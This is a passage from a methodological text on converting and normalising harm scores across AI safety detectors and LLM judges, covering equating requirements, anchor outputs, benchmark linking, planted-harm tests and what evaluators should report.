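| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score |
| Equity | It makes no difference to a model's result which detector scores it |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever models' outputs the evaluator uses to find it |

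Ordinary regression is unsuitable for converting scores between detectors because it isn't symmetric. Suppose the second detector's scores have a standard deviation ten times that of the first, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Regression would convert a score 0.2 above the first detector's average into one 1.6 above the second's, whereas adjusting only for the difference in scale would give 2. Using regression to convert the 1.6 back would give 0.128, not the original 0.2. Regression predicts scores well on average, but it pulls extreme ones towards the mean, so it would make very harmful outputs look milder.

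Population invariance is the most useful requirement to test. Suppose the conversion between two detectors' scores is 10x for one model's outputs and 10x + 1 for another's. The detectors then disagree about how harmful one model is relative to the other. A single conversion based on both sets of outputs would be about half a point wrong for each model, in opposite directions. Dorans and Holland introduced measures of how much conversions differ between groups. If the difference is large, the evaluator shouldn't use a single conversion, and needs human labels to find out which detector scores the models unevenly.

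Evaluators need to check that the requirements are met, because the arithmetic produces an answer either way. Dorans and Holland warned that when equating is inappropriate there is "rarely any indication in the data to alert us". Fisher (2001) disagrees in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, arguing that researchers find plenty of warnings when they check whether each item and each person fits a measurement model.

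Moses describes the requirements as aspirational, since real tests rarely meet them perfectly. The current list adds that testing conditions should be equal and that reliability should be high as well as equal. Refusal scores from open and multiple-choice questions would not meet the requirement of equal testing conditions, because the instruction to answer with a letter itself suppresses refusals.

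### Using anchors for safety scores

Suppose two instruments score the same three outputs. The first gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the second gives them 2, 4 and 6, so multiplying by 10 converts scores from the first scale to the second. Suppose the first instrument then gives one model's outputs an average of 0.5, and the second gives another model's outputs an average of 7. After conversion, the averages are 5 and 7, so the second model scores 2 points higher on the second scale.

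The anchors remove the difference in scale but not the difference between the models, because the evaluator calculates the conversion without using either model's average.

Two anchors determine a straight line, and the third tests whether a line is suitable. If the second instrument had scored the third anchor 9 instead of 6, no straight line would fit all three. In practice, three anchors wouldn't be enough, because one unusual output could distort the conversion. Anchors should also cover the range of scores that matters. These anchors don't show how the first instrument behaves above 0.6, where the most harmful outputs would be.

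Sunkavalli tested anchors on the essay judges and found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, the false-fail rate at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. But anchoring corrected only each judge's overall offset and didn't make the judges agree about which essays were better.

Anchors also help when a judge changes. Sunkavalli tested five changes of judge version, and all of them shifted scores. Without correction, the largest shift would have looked like a 133-point decline in the students' writing. Anchoring reduced this false decline to 0.1 points. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

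Models can serve as anchors too, if they have all taken the same tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this approach to put separate parts of a benchmark on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used it to link 38 benchmarks through 179 models, although no model had taken all of them. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

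score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes no predicted score, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every C and D and halving every α also changes nothing. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting D to 0 and α to 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande. The 2.65 they report for GPT-5 therefore means little by itself, but its distance from another model's value can be compared with other distances on the same scale.

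The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The same assumption could be riskier when comparing safety. A model may reliably refuse requests about weapons but handle conversations about self-harm badly, so evaluators who link tests of the two could mistake a real difference in behaviour for a difference in the tests' difficulty.

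### Planting a known difference

Evaluators can test a normalisation by making one model's outputs more harmful by a known amount and checking whether the normalised result changes. Hicks and Irizarry used the same principle in their simulations, where they knew which sites differed.

Suppose an evaluator takes 100 outputs from a model, two of them harmful, and replaces ten of the safe ones with outputs that people have labelled harmful. The violation rate rises from 2% to 12%. Suppose also that, before the replacement, the scores of the 98 safe outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1 and the two harmful ones score 0.8 and 1. The ten added outputs score between 0.85 and 0.95, averaging 0.9, and the safe outputs they replace have typical scores. No two outputs have the same score.

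| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 2% | 12% |
| Mean raw score | 0.067 | 0.152 |
| Mean percentile rank within the model | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Mean z-score within the model | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs flagged by a "top 5%" rule | 5 | 5 |
| Mean percentile rank in the original 100 outputs | 0.505 | 0.55 |

Normalising within the model fails the test because neither mean depends on how harmful the outputs are. The last row passes because its reference pool stays fixed, though the increase looks small next to a sixfold rise in violations.

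Min-max scaling within the model would pass the test here, because the lowest score is still 0 and the highest is still 1. But suppose the model starts with no harmful outputs and has 100 scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.1. Planting the same ten outputs then lowers its min-max mean from 0.50 to about 0.14, the reverse of what happened when the developer of model A fixed its worst answer. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test from several starting points, including a very safe model.

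The planted increase should be about as large as the smallest one that would affect a decision. If a one-point rise in the violation rate matters, replacing ten outputs in 1,000 is a better test than replacing ten in 100. The planted outputs should also resemble the model's own, since a judge may recognise a harmful text more easily if its style is unusual. They should go through the whole evaluation, including the judge. If the judge catches only seven of ten outputs planted among 100, the measured rate will rise by seven points instead of ten, and the shortfall is due to the judge's error rather than rescaling.

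In a second test, the evaluator creates a difference that normalisation should remove by multiplying all of one instrument's scores by 10, including its scores for the anchors. Raw scores fail because they make the model seem ten times as harmful. Within-model percentiles pass this test but failed the first one. Conversion through anchors passes both, because the anchors' scores change with the scale but not with the harmfulness of the model's other outputs.

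After planting harm in one model, the evaluator can also check the others. Their scores may change if the normalisation uses a shared pool, but their order shouldn't. The order of AFRL and PROMT_NMT did change when Knowles weakened the human translations.

### What to report

An evaluator should publish raw and normalised results together. Suppose the judge that scored five answers each from models A and B had a shipped threshold of 0.5. Part of the report could look like this:

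| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers above the shipped threshold | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Mean raw score | 0.104 | 0.454 |
| Mean percentile rank, all ten answers as the pool | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Mean percentile rank, A's answers as the pool | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The first row gives an absolute rate, which readers can compare with the amount of harm they are willing to accept. It should use the shipped threshold even if the evaluator also tests a better one. Readers can also see from the counts that, with only five answers per model, the averages aren't very reliable.

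The report should identify the reference pool precisely enough for someone else to rebuild it. It should name the models and their versions, the requests, the number of outputs from each model, the date, and the judge's version. The evaluator should also keep the outputs. During Sunkavalli's study, one provider withdrew access to a judge between the Portuguese and English essays, so there are no English scores from that judge. If the evaluator used anchors, the report should include their scores too, since a later evaluator could use them to detect a change in the judge.

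The evaluator should also report whether the ranking changes under other reasonable normalisations, such as a different fixed pool or a conversion based on different anchors. The evaluator should choose these alternatives before seeing the results, to avoid picking the one that gives the most convenient ranking. Within-model percentiles should be left out if the question is which model is more harmful, because they have already failed the planted-difference test.

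Some changes in ranking will be due to chance. Sunkavalli ranked the essay judges by their agreement with human scores and tested whether correcting for severity reversed the order of any pair. The largest apparent reversal was a difference of 0.029 in agreement, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. If two models swap places under another reasonable normalisation and their raw rates are too close to tell apart, evaluators should report them as tied.
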